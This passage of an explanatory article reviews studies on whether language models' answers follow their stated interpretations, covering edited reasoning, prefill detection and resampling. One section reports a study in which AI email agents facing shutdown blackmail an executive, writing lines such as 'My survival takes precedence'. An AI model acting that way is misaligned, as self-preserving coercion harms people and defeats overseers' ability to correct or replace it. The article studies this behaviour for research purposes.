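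Saparina and Lapata also trained a version of the model that listed answers without interpretations. It found every valid answer to 61.8% of the ambiguous Abg-CoQA questions, compared with 61.0% for the version that wrote interpretations. On Ambrosia, the figures were 71.8% without interpretations and 74.1% with them. Writing interpretations beside the answers evidently wasn't necessary for finding most of the valid answers. But both versions analysed the question at length before listing anything, so they could have worked out the interpretations during that analysis. The comparison also cannot show whether the version that wrote interpretations used them, because the two versions were trained separately.

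### Agreement between texts that never met

*Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) describes an older experiment that gave OpenAI models short number sequences that fit more than one rule. For example, the next number after 7, 11, 15 is 19 if the rule is 4x + 3, but 15 under another rule on the researchers' list. The researchers asked the model for the next number in one conversation and for the rule, written as a line of Python, in another, so neither answer could influence the other. They counted the two answers as consistent if the rule generated both the original sequence and the model's next number.

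| Model | Consistent | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 66.9% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 15.2% |

The chance column shows how often the number and the rule would match if an equally accurate model picked among the valid answers at random. They matched far more often than that, even though each came from a conversation that didn't include the other. Each model had the same preferences in both conversations, which was enough to produce this agreement. Telling the models to choose at random when several rules fit made little difference.

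These models are long out of date, but the argument does not depend on their age. If two separate conversations can agree 82% of the time, a high rate of agreement within one reply is weak evidence that the answer used the stated interpretation, because a model's tendency to interpret a question the same way each time could produce much of that agreement.

Bartsch and colleagues also showed each model its own rule and number and asked whether the two were consistent. The two weaker models tended to answer yes when they were inconsistent, and GPT-4 underestimated its consistency by a wide margin. So asking these models whether their answers followed their interpretations would not have been a good substitute for checking.

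The researchers could read token probabilities only for text-davinci-003. They tested whether it ranked another valid continuation above every invalid one, and it almost always did. The model gave one answer but still assigned some probability to the alternatives. It ranked another valid rule above every invalid one much less often, at a best rate of 0.3, possibly because rules are harder to work out.

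Later results suggest that models seldom produce a second reading on their own. When Saparina and Lapata sampled ten answers from the untrained Qwen3 4B to each ambiguous Ambrosia question, the ten never covered all of a question's readings. The five SQL-only samples that Xu and colleagues drew also mostly repeated one reading. These results are consistent with the earlier finding, since an alternative can rank second and still be too improbable to appear in ten samples. The models may still be able to give the other answer. As Tang and colleagues point out, a model that could give several valid answers commits to one interpretation by giving any of them.

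### When the preferred reading wins

Such preferences can override an interpretation that someone has stated outright. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested six models on 49 names that can refer to a company or to something else, such as Apple, Jaguar and Amazon. They first confirmed that every model could describe both meanings. They then asked for a property that only one of the two could have, such as a founding year, and checked whether the model had answered about the right thing, even if the fact it gave was wrong.

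The models took the right reading 85.3% of the time. Half of the prompts also included the type, as in "the founding year of company Apple". On these prompts, the models were right 99.0% of the time when the correct reading was their preferred one, but only 85.1% of the time when it was the other one. When asked for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", Mixtral replied that Boeing is a company. The preferred reading was usually the one with the more popular Wikipedia page.

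The user, not the model, supplied the interpretation in these prompts, so the result applies to restatements only by inference. It suggests that a model's answer will nearly always follow a restatement of its preferred reading, and that a mismatch is more likely when the model restates a reading it would not have chosen. The gap also varied a lot between models. When the type was named, Llama-3 70B was right about every name under the less preferred reading, while the much smaller Gemma was right about 69.4% of them.

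Sedova and colleagues turned each model's answers into yes-or-no questions and asked the same model to confirm them. None of the models confirmed all of its answers. In one reply, GPT-3.5 answered "No" when asked whether Walt Disney was born on December 5, 1901, then said that he was born on that date. The "No" came before the explanation, so the explanation played no part in producing it.

### Perfect agreement with no dependence

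A label written to fit a finished answer can agree with it every time. For example, the pipeline that Xu and colleagues built to create their request sets generates a SQL query, and then a program translates the query into English, covering its joins, filters, formulas and treatment of ties. The same query always yields the same description. Because the description is derived from the query, the two always agree, and changing the description would not change the query. On the measures set out earlier, F_ID would be 1 and F_Strong would be 0.

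A language model may write its query first and then explain it, or choose a query during its hidden reasoning and put the explanation at the top of the reply. In both cases it is describing a query it has already chosen, and the description may be inaccurate. The better a model is at describing its own SQL, the more often its explanation and query will agree, whether or not the explanation influenced the query. Higher agreement from one model to the next may therefore reflect only better description.

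Low agreement does not prove that answers are independent of the restatement either. A model could take its interpretation entirely from the restatement and still often give answers that disagree with it, because of calculation errors. A disagreement is most informative when the answer exactly matches what the other interpretation implies, because a random error would seldom produce that value.

### Whether readers can see the dependence

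Readers naturally assume that a restatement led to the matching answer below it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this kind of intuition on reasoning traces. The researchers split the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B wrote for 15 school word problems into sentences. For each target sentence, they removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the target again with random sampling switched off. If the new sentence had a clearly different meaning, the target depended on the removed sentence. Another model rated the similarity of the new and original sentences from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted 2 or below as a change, counted 8 or above as no change, and excluded the scores in between.

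Eighty people then saw the reasoning with four earlier sentences marked, exactly one of which had changed the target. They also saw the beginning of the sentence the model wrote when that one was missing. All reported having at least a bachelor's degree, and they could earn a bonus for a good score. Each answered 50 questions. They picked the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. A technical background, experience with AI and time spent on the question made no detectable difference.

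Even when at least 50% of the participants chose the same sentence, which happened on half of the questions, that choice was right only about 40% of the time. Their accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is below chance.

One question shows why the task is so hard. The problem says that James runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing the obvious source, an earlier sentence in the reasoning that gives the same length, changed nothing, presumably because the model could still read the length in the problem. Removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." led the model to a different thought.

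The example also shows that the test is limited, because removing a filler phrase may change the next sentence without changing the final answer, which is what matters for a restatement. The participants were also judging arithmetic reasoning, and a single sentence that chooses between two readings may be easier to judge. But in the sprint example, the obvious source was not the correct one because the model had the same information elsewhere. Restatements have the same problem, since the original question is still in the text.

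## Replacing the restatement to see whether the answer changes

A reader can't see whether a model used its restatement, so an experimenter has to change the restatement and run the model again. For ambiguous questions, the replacement test has six steps:

1. Choose questions with two readings that lead to different answers, both of which the model can compute.
2. Ask the model each question, with an instruction to state its interpretation before answering. Record the restatement and the answer, and check whether they agree.
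3. Write a restatement of the other reading, in the same style and at about the same length. Work out the target answer now, before running anything.
4. Put the new restatement where the model's own stood, as the opening of its reply, and delete everything the model wrote after it.
5. Let the model continue from there, with the question and the instructions unchanged.
6. Compare the new answer with the target. Record whether it is the target, the old answer or neither.

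Step 4 needs a model that lets the experimenter write the start of its reply. Somov and colleagues, who edited grading checklists and other written steps, gave each model the original task and the start of a reply, which contained the edited checklist and ended at "Final grade:", so the model only had to supply the number. They used open models because most closed ones don't allow this much control. An experimenter with a closed model could put the new restatement in the user's message, but the model might follow it more readily as a user's instruction than as its own words.

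Hidden reasoning is another obstacle, because replacing the visible restatement leaves that reasoning unchanged. Somov and colleagues turned off the reasoning mode of the Qwen 3 models in their tests. The alternative is to edit the reasoning too, which means changing much more text.

The new restatement must not contain the answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models worked solutions to school maths problems in which every step was right but the last line stated a wrong result. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that result 63–100% of the time, a 14-billion-parameter model 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter model about 1% of the time. A smaller model given a restatement such as "I take this to mean the ratio of averages, which is $1.50" could therefore answer $1.50 just by copying it.

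### The film request with its controls

Suppose a model reads the film-rental request, writes that it will average each film's daily price, and answers $2.00. The experimenter then runs the same request under several conditions.

| Condition | Text in place of the restatement | Answer if the model uses the restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | "I divide the average price by the average rental duration." | $1.50 |
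| Paraphrase of the same reading | "For each film I divide the price by the days, then take the mean." | $2.00 |
| Irrelevant edit | The original sentence, plus "Prices are in US dollars." | $2.00 |
| No restatement | Nothing | The model's default, probably $2.00 |
| Competence control | Nothing, but the request itself asks for average price divided by average duration | $1.50 |

The result is clearest if the answer changes to $1.50 under the replacement but stays at $2.00 under the paraphrase and the irrelevant edit. If the paraphrase also changes the answer, the model may be reacting to any interference with its text. An answer of $2.00 under the replacement suggests that the model bypassed the restatement, provided it gave $1.50 in the competence control.

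The replacement sentence in the table is close to a formula, so a model could turn it into SQL almost word for word. A second wording of the same reading would help, such as "I pool all the films and divide total price by total days". For the two films, that is $12 over 8 days, again $1.50. A model that follows both wordings is probably responding to what they mean.

The condition without a restatement shows which reading the model takes by default. If the model already answers $1.50 in that condition, the same answer after the replacement is not evidence that it used the new sentence. Garcia recommends a similar control for studies of edited reasoning, because a model that does just as well from the question alone may not be using the reasoning.

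A model can strongly favour one reading of an ambiguous request by default. Xu and colleagues studied 61 sets of database requests about ties and counting, each with two possible readings, one of which is usually intended in benchmark questions. Among main answers that fitted one of the two readings, 76–91% fitted the usual one, depending on the model. But on real benchmark questions about ties and counting, the models more often took the other reading, so an experimenter has to measure the default for each question. Replacing the default reading with the alternative is the harder test of whether the answer follows the restatement. Running the test in the opposite direction as well would show how much of the result comes from the default.

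### Earlier tests on the chain of thought

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied several of these manipulations to written reasoning. Their main model had 175 billion parameters and answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They used each test to try to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness and did not expect any test to prove that the reasoning was faithful.

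In the truncation test, researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it for an answer. If the answer after one sentence is the same as the answer after five, the model had probably settled on its conclusion before the last four. In another test for the same fault, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continued from there.

The researchers also tested whether the wording of the reasoning could carry information that human readers wouldn't notice. They had a model that couldn't see the question paraphrase the reasoning, and accuracy hardly changed. To test whether reasoning helps only because writing more text gives the model more computation before it answers, they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy on any task.

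The reasoning affected answers much more on some tasks than on others. On algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on three sets of mostly school-level science questions. It could also change answers without improving them. On a set of text-completion questions, reasoning lowered accuracy from 71% to 66%, yet it affected the answer more than it did on four tasks where it raised accuracy. A restatement could likewise determine which calculation a model performs without making it more likely to choose the reading the user meant.

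The mistake test is the closest of these to a replacement test, but it has no target answer. In one example, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers' second model changed 24% to 20%, and the first model correctly worked out that this gave 6%. Since 6% wasn't one of the options, it chose 4.67%. The test counts this as a changed answer, but it would have counted a confused guess the same way.

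Zaman and Srivastava later used filler text as a faithfulness test on its own. They replaced all of a model's reasoning with a single "..." and counted the reasoning as unfaithful if the answer stayed the same. This test would work badly for restatements, for the same reason that deleting them would.

### Edited steps with known targets

Somov and colleagues ran replacement tests with known targets on twelve open models from 2024 and 2025, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. They used four tasks in which a fixed rule turns the written step into the answer.

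| Task | Written step | Edit | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Checklist of true/false items | Flip items | 1,233 |
| Fact-checking claims | Yes/no answers to sub-questions | Flip answers | 178 |
| Checking statements against tables | Query on the table | Change columns or operators | 1,252 |
| Predicting a program's output | Line-by-line trace | Change a variable's value | 788 |

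F_ID is the share of answers that matched the model's own written step, and F_Strong is the share that also matched the edited one. On grading, fact-checking and program traces, F_Strong was on average about 18–23 percentage points lower than F_ID. In fact-checking, F_ID averaged about 0.72 and F_Strong about 0.49, so roughly a third of the answers that had agreed with the model's own sub-questions did not follow the edited ones.

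The gap was only about 7 points on the table task, but agreement there was already low, averaging about 0.29. More answers matched the edited query (about 0.48) than matched the model's own query. Somov and colleagues attribute this to an unstable link between the models' queries and their answers. The small gap therefore isn't evidence that the models relied on their queries.

The Qwen 3 models show how differently two of the tasks behave as models get larger.

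| Qwen 3 model | Grading: F_ID | Grading: F_Strong | Traces: F_ID | Traces: F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4B | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 8B | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 14B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 32B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 235B | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

On the program traces, the largest model's answer agreed with its own trace 74% of the time, the highest rate of any model tested, but only 16% of its answers also followed the edited trace. On grading, by contrast, the larger models mostly did well on both measures.

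Miscalculation explains some of the gap between F_ID and F_Strong, since most of the gap disappeared when a program calculated the answer from the written step. Somov and colleagues nevertheless think that the larger Qwen models bypassed the trace and worked out the output from the code.

### Corrections and counterfactual edits

The researchers either introduced an error into a model's correct checklist, which they call a counterfactual edit, or replaced a wrong checklist with the right one, which they call a correction. In one correction, a model had given a student's chemistry answer a grade of 6. The right checklist had only two true items, and the model changed the grade to 2 when given that checklist.

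Most models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. The difference was largest for grading and table-checking, and smallest for fact-checking. Somov and colleagues conclude that editing the written step disturbs a right answer more easily than it repairs a wrong one.

After either kind of edit, the model still has the original input, which favours its earlier answer. This could explain why models resist edits, but not why they resist corrections more. One possible explanation is that the two kinds of edit involve different questions. Corrections apply only where the model got the written step wrong, and those questions are probably harder. A model that couldn't fill in a checklist properly may also be worse at working out what the corrected checklist implies. An experimenter would have to apply both kinds of edit to the same questions to separate the effect of the edit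 from the difficulty of the question.

This matters because users would normally intervene by correcting a restatement. But the distinction doesn't apply neatly when a question allows two readings, because neither restatement is an error. The closest equivalent is a change towards or away from the model's default reading.

### Why a model that can answer directly uses the written step less

The tasks differ in how well a model can do without the written step. With no sub-questions to fill in, the models got the fact-checking verdict right 82% of the time on average, because the claim and the evidence are often enough to reach it. Without a checklist, they got only 27% of the chemistry grades right, because a grade is a count of checklist items and is hard to guess from the student's answer.

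An edited step is less likely to change the answer when the input alone strongly suggests one. A model that can work out a short program's output without the trace can give the right output whatever the trace contains. Models with better coding ability can do this more often, which would explain why the largest Qwen model so rarely followed edited traces.

Lanham and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023. On seven of their eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. When they gave the models sums of varying length, reasoning changed fewer answers as the models got larger and as the sums got easier. They suggest that a model has little need for the reasoning when it can already predict the answer confidently.

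What a model writes can still affect its answer, even when it could have answered directly. Filling in the sub-questions lowered average fact-checking accuracy from 82% to 59%, so the written step affected the verdicts.

### A driving model that followed the injected text

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), Lin, Zhou and colleagues at the carmaker Li Auto found much stronger dependence in a driving model. The model receives camera images and a task, such as leaving an underground car park. It describes the scene, reasons about the signs and then gives a direction.

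The researchers kept the images the same but replaced the model's reasoning with a fixed passage that discussed a right-turn exit sign and ended with the decision to turn right. The model's navigation F1 score fell from 72.14 to 11.84 out of 100. This score measures how well the model's directions match the correct ones, not how many answers changed to "turn right". Still, it would not have fallen so far if the model had ignored the passage.

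The researchers then checked whether the model was merely copying direction words. They kept the model's description of each scene but reversed the direction words in the reasoning. In one case, the text still mentioned a left-turn sign for the lift, but its conclusion was that the car should turn right. The score fell to 16.80. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the model follows the conclusion of the reasoning and does not just match words.

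This control doesn't rule out copying, because both passages state the decision outright. A model that repeated the last direction it had read would have scored badly on both. The second result suggests that the stated decision outweighed the reasons for it, since the left-turn sign was still in the text. A better control would change the sign in the description and remove the concluding sentence, so that the model had to draw the conclusion itself.

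On a second task, in which the model plots points for the car to follow, the same kinds of edit made little difference. The average error rose from 1.83 metres to 2.00 with the fixed passage and to 1.88 with the direction words reversed. Fewer of the reasoning passages for this task contained direction words, so the reversal was incomplete. Replacing the reasoning with padding, which contradicts nothing, also had less effect here. It made the correct path only about 1.1 times less likely, compared with about six times less likely for the correct direction on the navigation task.

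The navigation result doesn't fit well with the idea that a model relies less on the written step when it can answer directly. A version trained without reasoning scored 73.49, so a model could do the task about as well directly from the images. Training may explain the difference. The version that reasons first had learned from about 175,000 examples whose reasoning usually ended by stating the decision, so repeating that decision would nearly always have been right.

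### What carries over to restatements

None of these figures measures how often answers follow restatements. A restatement is more like a checklist than like the driving model's reasoning, because it specifies which calculation to perform but not the result. The navigation score may have collapsed because the model copies a decision from its reasoning. A good restatement would not contain that decision, so the collapse is weak evidence that answers follow restatements.

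The edited checklists and traces also differ from replaced restatements because the edits make them false. A flipped checklist item contradicts the student's answer, and a trace in which 3 + 1 is 7 contradicts the program. A model that disregards such an edit may have noticed the error. The question allows the other reading, so a model has less reason to reject a restatement of it. Models would probably follow replaced restatements more often than they followed these edits, but this is an inference.

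There are also two reasons to think that replacing the restatement might not change the answer. First, a capable model can answer the film request without restating it, so it could still answer from the question alone when a restatement is present. Second, a model can follow its preferred reading even when the user has named the other one, as Sedova and colleagues found with names such as Jaguar, and a restatement in the model's own reply may not override that preference either.

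An experimenter could test whether a model is less likely to follow a replacement restatement when the question doesn't permit the new reading. Some questions look ambiguous but have only one reasonable reading. For example, both of Xu and colleagues' reviewer models accepted only one reading of the question about double-bonded oxygen. If a model followed replacements on ambiguous questions but not on questions like this one, it would be checking the restatement against the question. If it followed them equally often on both, that would suggest that it either accepts whatever restatement its reply begins with or ignores the restatement in both cases.

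### The nearest experiments on ambiguous questions

No published experiment appears to have replaced a model's own restatement on AmbigQA, Ambrosia or Abg-CoQA, the three main datasets mentioned so far, so there is no direct figure for how often answers on them follow a replaced restatement. Saparina and Lapata compared models trained to write interpretations with models trained to leave them out, using Ambrosia and Abg-CoQA. Other studies impose a reading on the model through the request rather than through its restatement.

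Xu and colleagues came closest to this test, using their own database requests. They left the ambiguous request unchanged and added one sentence describing the reading the user had picked. The four models computed 80.7% of 363 such readings correctly, about the same as when the reading was part of the request from the start. They also tried this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol on 85 questions from BIRD, a standard benchmark for database questions, and the models gave the intended result 58.2% of the time. BIRD questions are difficult for other reasons too, so many of those errors may be unrelated to the added sentence.

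Current models can evidently act on a one-sentence description of a reading, but here the sentence came from the user, and a model has good reason to treat a user's clarification as binding. The 80.7% is better treated as a rough ceiling for a replacement test on these requests, because it already reflects the cases where the model could not write the right query under any wording.

*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) similarly asked six models the original AmbigQA questions and then the versions that annotators had written to specify one reading. Specifying the reading raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the intended reading from 59.1% to 68.7%, but Qwen3-8B's only from 33.1% to 33.7%. Baan and colleagues think some models lack the facts needed to answer the specified reading.

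They also counted answers that were right for any of the listed readings. With the reading specified, Gemini scored 74.2% on this looser measure, so 5.5% of all its answers were right for a reading it had not been asked about. Clear questions have only one reading, so these answers all came from the 58.5% of questions that were ambiguous, and they make up about 9% of the answers to those questions. The same calculation gives about 11% for Qwen3-14B.

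Baan and colleagues suggest that a model may presuppose one reading of a question so strongly that it ignores the specified one, perhaps because it doesn't know the answer under that reading. Such questions fail the competence control for a replacement test, since the model answered the wrong reading even when the question stated the right one outright.

*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) describes a system in which the model answers a question under one supplied interpretation. The prompt instructs the model to follow that interpretation even if it points to something obscure, rather than fall back on the most famous answer. A replacement test could include a similar instruction as a separate condition, but that condition would measure both how well the model obeys the instruction and how much it relies on its restatement.

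AmbigQA already provides material for a direct test, since it lists a specific question and an answer for each reading its annotators found. For example, the answer to "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" is Merry Clayton if the question means the recording, but Lisa Fischer if it means the tour. If a model writes that the question means the recording and answers "Merry Clayton", the experimenter can change "the recording" to "the tour" and let the model continue from there. If the model follows the new restatement, it should answer "Lisa Fischer". As a competence control, the experimenter can ask who sang it on tour, to check that the model knows the answer.

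## Errors in text edits, and what resampling and activation patching add

Suppose the experimenter changes "the recording" to "the tour" in the model's restatement and the model still answers "Merry Clayton". Its answers may never have depended on the restatement. But the model may usually answer from its restatement and have departed from this one because it would not have written it, in which case the test gives a false negative. The test can also give a false positive if the model answers "Lisa Fischer" because it follows whatever text opens its reply, although it normally gets its answer straight from the question.

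False negatives are most likely with off-policy edits, which insert text the model would be unlikely to write at that point. Resampling avoids such edits by using restatements the model wrote. Activation patching changes the model's internal state instead of the text.

### How a model can undo an edit

A model sometimes undoes an edit openly, by writing something like "Wait, this probably means the recording." Corrections it doesn't mention are harder to spot. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes into the reasoning of open models. In one problem, the model's reasoning carried an inserted 3 + 4 = 6 through to a total of $20, but its final answer was the correct $18. On GSM8K problems with an inserted mistake, three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right answer after visibly wrong reasoning 55–78% of the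 time, and corrected the mistake within the reasoning less than 6% of the time.

When the same models' unedited reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, their final answer was right in only about 7–11% of cases. Part of the difference from the results with inserted mistakes is probably that models make their own mistakes on problems they find hard, while most of the inserted mistakes went into problems they could solve. Still, a test that relied on inserted mistakes would have badly underestimated how closely these models' answers normally match their reasoning.

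An edited restatement gives a model less to correct, because the question allows the new reading. But models also return to their usual answer when the inserted text contains no mistake. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* with questions of taste, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They chose questions on which each model had a consistent preference, inserted text arguing for the other option, and let the model continue. They then asked the model whether it had written all the text itself.

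The researchers' closest equivalent to editing a restatement was inserting about 25 words at the start of the visible reply. In 12% of these trials, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but still claimed the inserted words as its own. In another 28%, it recognised that the words weren't its own but went along with them. The first outcome was more common when the researchers inserted reasoning (25%) or made up a whole earlier reply (28%).

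Claude models flagged inserted reasoning much more often when another model had reworded it, but they did not consistently resist it more. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's preference. An experimenter who imitates the model's style may therefore keep it from noticing the edit, but the model may still return to its default reading.

That return can be a genuine bypass rather than a false negative, since some models may have such a strong default that they would give the same answer regardless of what they wrote in their reply. To tell the two apart, the experimenter needs to know what the model answers after it has written the other reading on its own.

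Open reasoning models seem to notice edits less. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them. They detected changes no better than chance without a warning, and only modestly better than chance when warned that someone might have altered their reasoning. In a separate test, the researchers told the models that one step had changed and asked which. On one set of exam questions, the models located an irrelevant inserted step 42.5–89.5% of the time, but a paraphrased or deleted step only a few per cent of the time. A restatement edited to give a different interpretation would still be fluent and on topic, so these models would probably not notice the edit.

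If the answer changes in the paraphrase control, the model may be responding to the change in style. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports that, across nearly three million edited reasoning chains, models mostly recovered from false facts, random characters and unrelated text. But rewording a correct chain lowered accuracy, apparently because it removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check". The effect should be smaller for a restatement, which is only a sentence long. However, early edits did more damage than late ones, and a restatement comes at the very start.

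### When a model goes along with an edit

In an ordinary reply to the film request, the question and the restatement both point to daily prices, so the answer of $2.00 could come from either. The edit changes the restatement to dividing the averages, which creates a conflict because the question still favours daily prices. A model that tends to keep its replies consistent will then answer $1.50. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) object to text editing because the model may simply be rereading an inconsistent transcript.

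This answer depends on the restatement by the definition used so far, since a different restatement changed it in the implied way. But that doesn't show that the original $2.00 came from the original restatement. A user who wants to correct the model's reading needs the model to follow the new text, and it does, but an auditor learns much less from the edit about how the model arrived at $2.00.

### Inserting text the model might have written

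*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared handwritten insertions with on-policy ones, which the model could plausibly have produced from the text so far. In the main scenario, an AI system that handles a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the system. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or a wish to pause, and looked at what the model wrote next.

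In the on-policy version, the model wrote many possible next sentences, and those with the intended meaning were kept. The comparison also covered a whistleblowing scenario and maths problems.

| Setting | No effect: handwritten | No effect: resampled | Changed plan: handwritten | Changed plan: resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
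| Maths | 9.2% | 32.3% | 64.7% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no local effect about twice as often as resampled ones, but nearly the same share of each changed the model's plan. Most of the difference was in how often the model acknowledged the sentence and then continued as before. Their effects on the final decision differed more. Handwritten sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail, while some kinds of resampled sentence eliminated it.

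Sentences that the same model had written in other contexts did no better than handwritten ones, and had no local effect 27.6% of the time. The effect evidently depended on whether the sentence fitted its place, not on who wrote it. So an experimenter can't make an edit on-policy just by borrowing a restatement that the model wrote for another question.

On maths problems the pattern reversed, and handwritten sentences had an effect more often. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context. It is unclear which pattern restatements would follow, because choosing an interpretation is a decision, while answering under it often requires calculation.

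### Measuring a sentence's importance

Resampling can also measure how much a sentence matters. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, took a sentence from a model's reasoning and generated 100 continuations with it in place and 100 from just before it. They kept only those continuations from the second set whose new sentence had a different meaning, and compared the final answers:

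importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A | S replaced by a different meaning) ‖ p(A | S kept) ]

Here S is the sentence and A is the final answer. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions become more different.

The study applied this method to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's solutions to ten hard maths problems. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than those that did the calculations. Sentences that set up or rephrased the problem, the closest category to a restatement, were only 2.4% of the total. The appendix describes their importance as moderate to high and charts it, but the text gives no number. The finding is encouraging, but most of these sentences would have restated a problem with only one reasonable reading, so they did not choose between interpretations.

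Bogdan and colleagues judged differences in meaning with a program that scores how similar two sentences are. That could fail for restatements, because a similarity score might count "the average of each film's daily price" and "the average price divided by the average duration" as equivalent when they share most of their words. A person or a model would need to read the restatements and sort them.

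Removing a sentence may also achieve little if the model writes the same thing again two lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure resilience, the number of times they have to resample before an idea stops reappearing. They resample from the sentence's position, find the sentence in the new text closest in meaning, and resample again from there if the match is close enough. A second measure of importance uses only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

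In the blackmail scenario, the models often wrote sentences that looked like the motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". But these sentences disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, and their importance on the stricter measure was only 0.001–0.003, which means they had almost no effect on whether the models committed blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan mattered more. Self-preservation may still have influenced the models internally, because the study examined only their text. Similarly, a restated interpretation may look like the basis for an answer without being one.

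The stricter measure could mislead in a replacement test. Suppose an experimenter replaces the daily-price restatement in 100 runs. In 60 of them, the model never mentions daily prices again and answers $1.50. In the other 40, it returns to daily prices and answers $2.00. If the experimenter keeps only the runs in which daily prices stay absent, the model appears to follow the new restatement every time. The rate over all runs is 60%, which is the rate a user would see when correcting the model.

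### Sampling restatements instead of editing them

If the restatement is the first thing the model writes, resampling can be simpler. The experimenter asks the same question many times, groups the replies by the interpretation they state, and compares the answers. This measures a causal effect, although such a comparison would normally show only a correlation.

As before, X is the question and Y the answer, but M now stands for the exact text of the restatement. The probability that the model writes a particular restatement m and then gives a particular answer y is

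P(M = m, Y = y | X) = P(M = m | X) · P(Y = y | X, M = m)

An intervention that sets M to m takes away the first factor on the right, because the model no longer chooses the restatement. It leaves the second factor alone, because the model computes everything after the restatement from the question and the restatement. So

P(Y = y | X, do(M = m)) = P(Y = y | X, M = m)

The model keeps no record of having written m beyond the tokens themselves, so it calculates the same probabilities for what comes next, apart from tiny rounding differences, whether it wrote those tokens or an experimenter pasted them in. Models that recognise inserted text, as Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes did, must be reacting to text they were unlikely to write.

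Any leaning towards one reading that the model forms before it writes comes from the question, which is the same in every run. That leaning can make the model favour daily prices overall, but it can't explain why the runs that state daily prices end in different answers from the runs that state a ratio.

Agreement therefore becomes informative when the stated reading varies between runs of the same question and the answer varies with it.

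Many wordings can express one reading, so the experimenter has to group them. For reading B,

P(Y = y | X, group B) = Σ P(Y = y | X, do(M = m)) · P(M = m | X, group B)

where the sum runs over all the restatements in the group. This is the average effect of the wordings, weighted by how often the model uses each. Whoever sorts the restatements should not see the answers, or the answers may influence the sorting.

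Suppose a model answers the film request 200 times. It states daily prices in 180 replies, nine of which give $1.50. It states the ratio of averages in 20 replies, and 16 of those give $1.50. The share of replies giving $1.50 is 0.05 in the first group and 0.80 in the second, a difference of 0.75, so the answer depends heavily on the restatement. With only 20 replies in the smaller group, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.18 either way.

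The method only requires reading replies, so it also works on closed models that don't let anyone write the start of a reply, as long as they use no hidden reasoning. The main practical difficulty is that the less common interpretation may hardly ever appear, as in Saparina and Lapata's samples of ten answers. Bogdan and colleagues likewise found that resampled set-up sentences differed in meaning less often than planning sentences did, and warn that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten resampled sentences differ in meaning.

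Sampling the restatement with more randomness would produce more variety. The experimenter can then sample the answer at the normal setting, since P(Y | X, M = m) is the same however m was chosen. The extra restatements are less typical of the model, but it still generated them in response to this question.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The equation holds for exact text, but the experimenter wants to compare interpretations, and the restatements in the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, the model might spell out a formula whenever it chooses the ratio but describe daily prices only loosely. The comparison would then partly measure how explicit the restatement was. The experimenter could pair restatements of similar length and style from the two groups. Rewriting them to match would reintroduce off-policy text, and von Recum and colleagues found that even faithful rewording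 can affect the result.

Hidden reasoning is a more serious problem. If the model thinks before it replies, the thinking R can influence both the restatement and the answer. Reading the replies and setting the restatement then give different averages:

P(Y | X, M = m) = Σ_r P(Y | X, r, m) · P(r | X, m)

P(Y | X, do(M = m)) = Σ_r P(Y | X, r, m) · P(r | X)

The weights differ because a reply that states the ratio is likely to follow thinking that chose the ratio. Suppose the thinking chooses the ratio in 10% of runs, and the model then copies its choice separately into the restatement and the answer. The grouped comparison gives a difference of 1, the highest possible, yet changing the restatement would have no effect on the answer.

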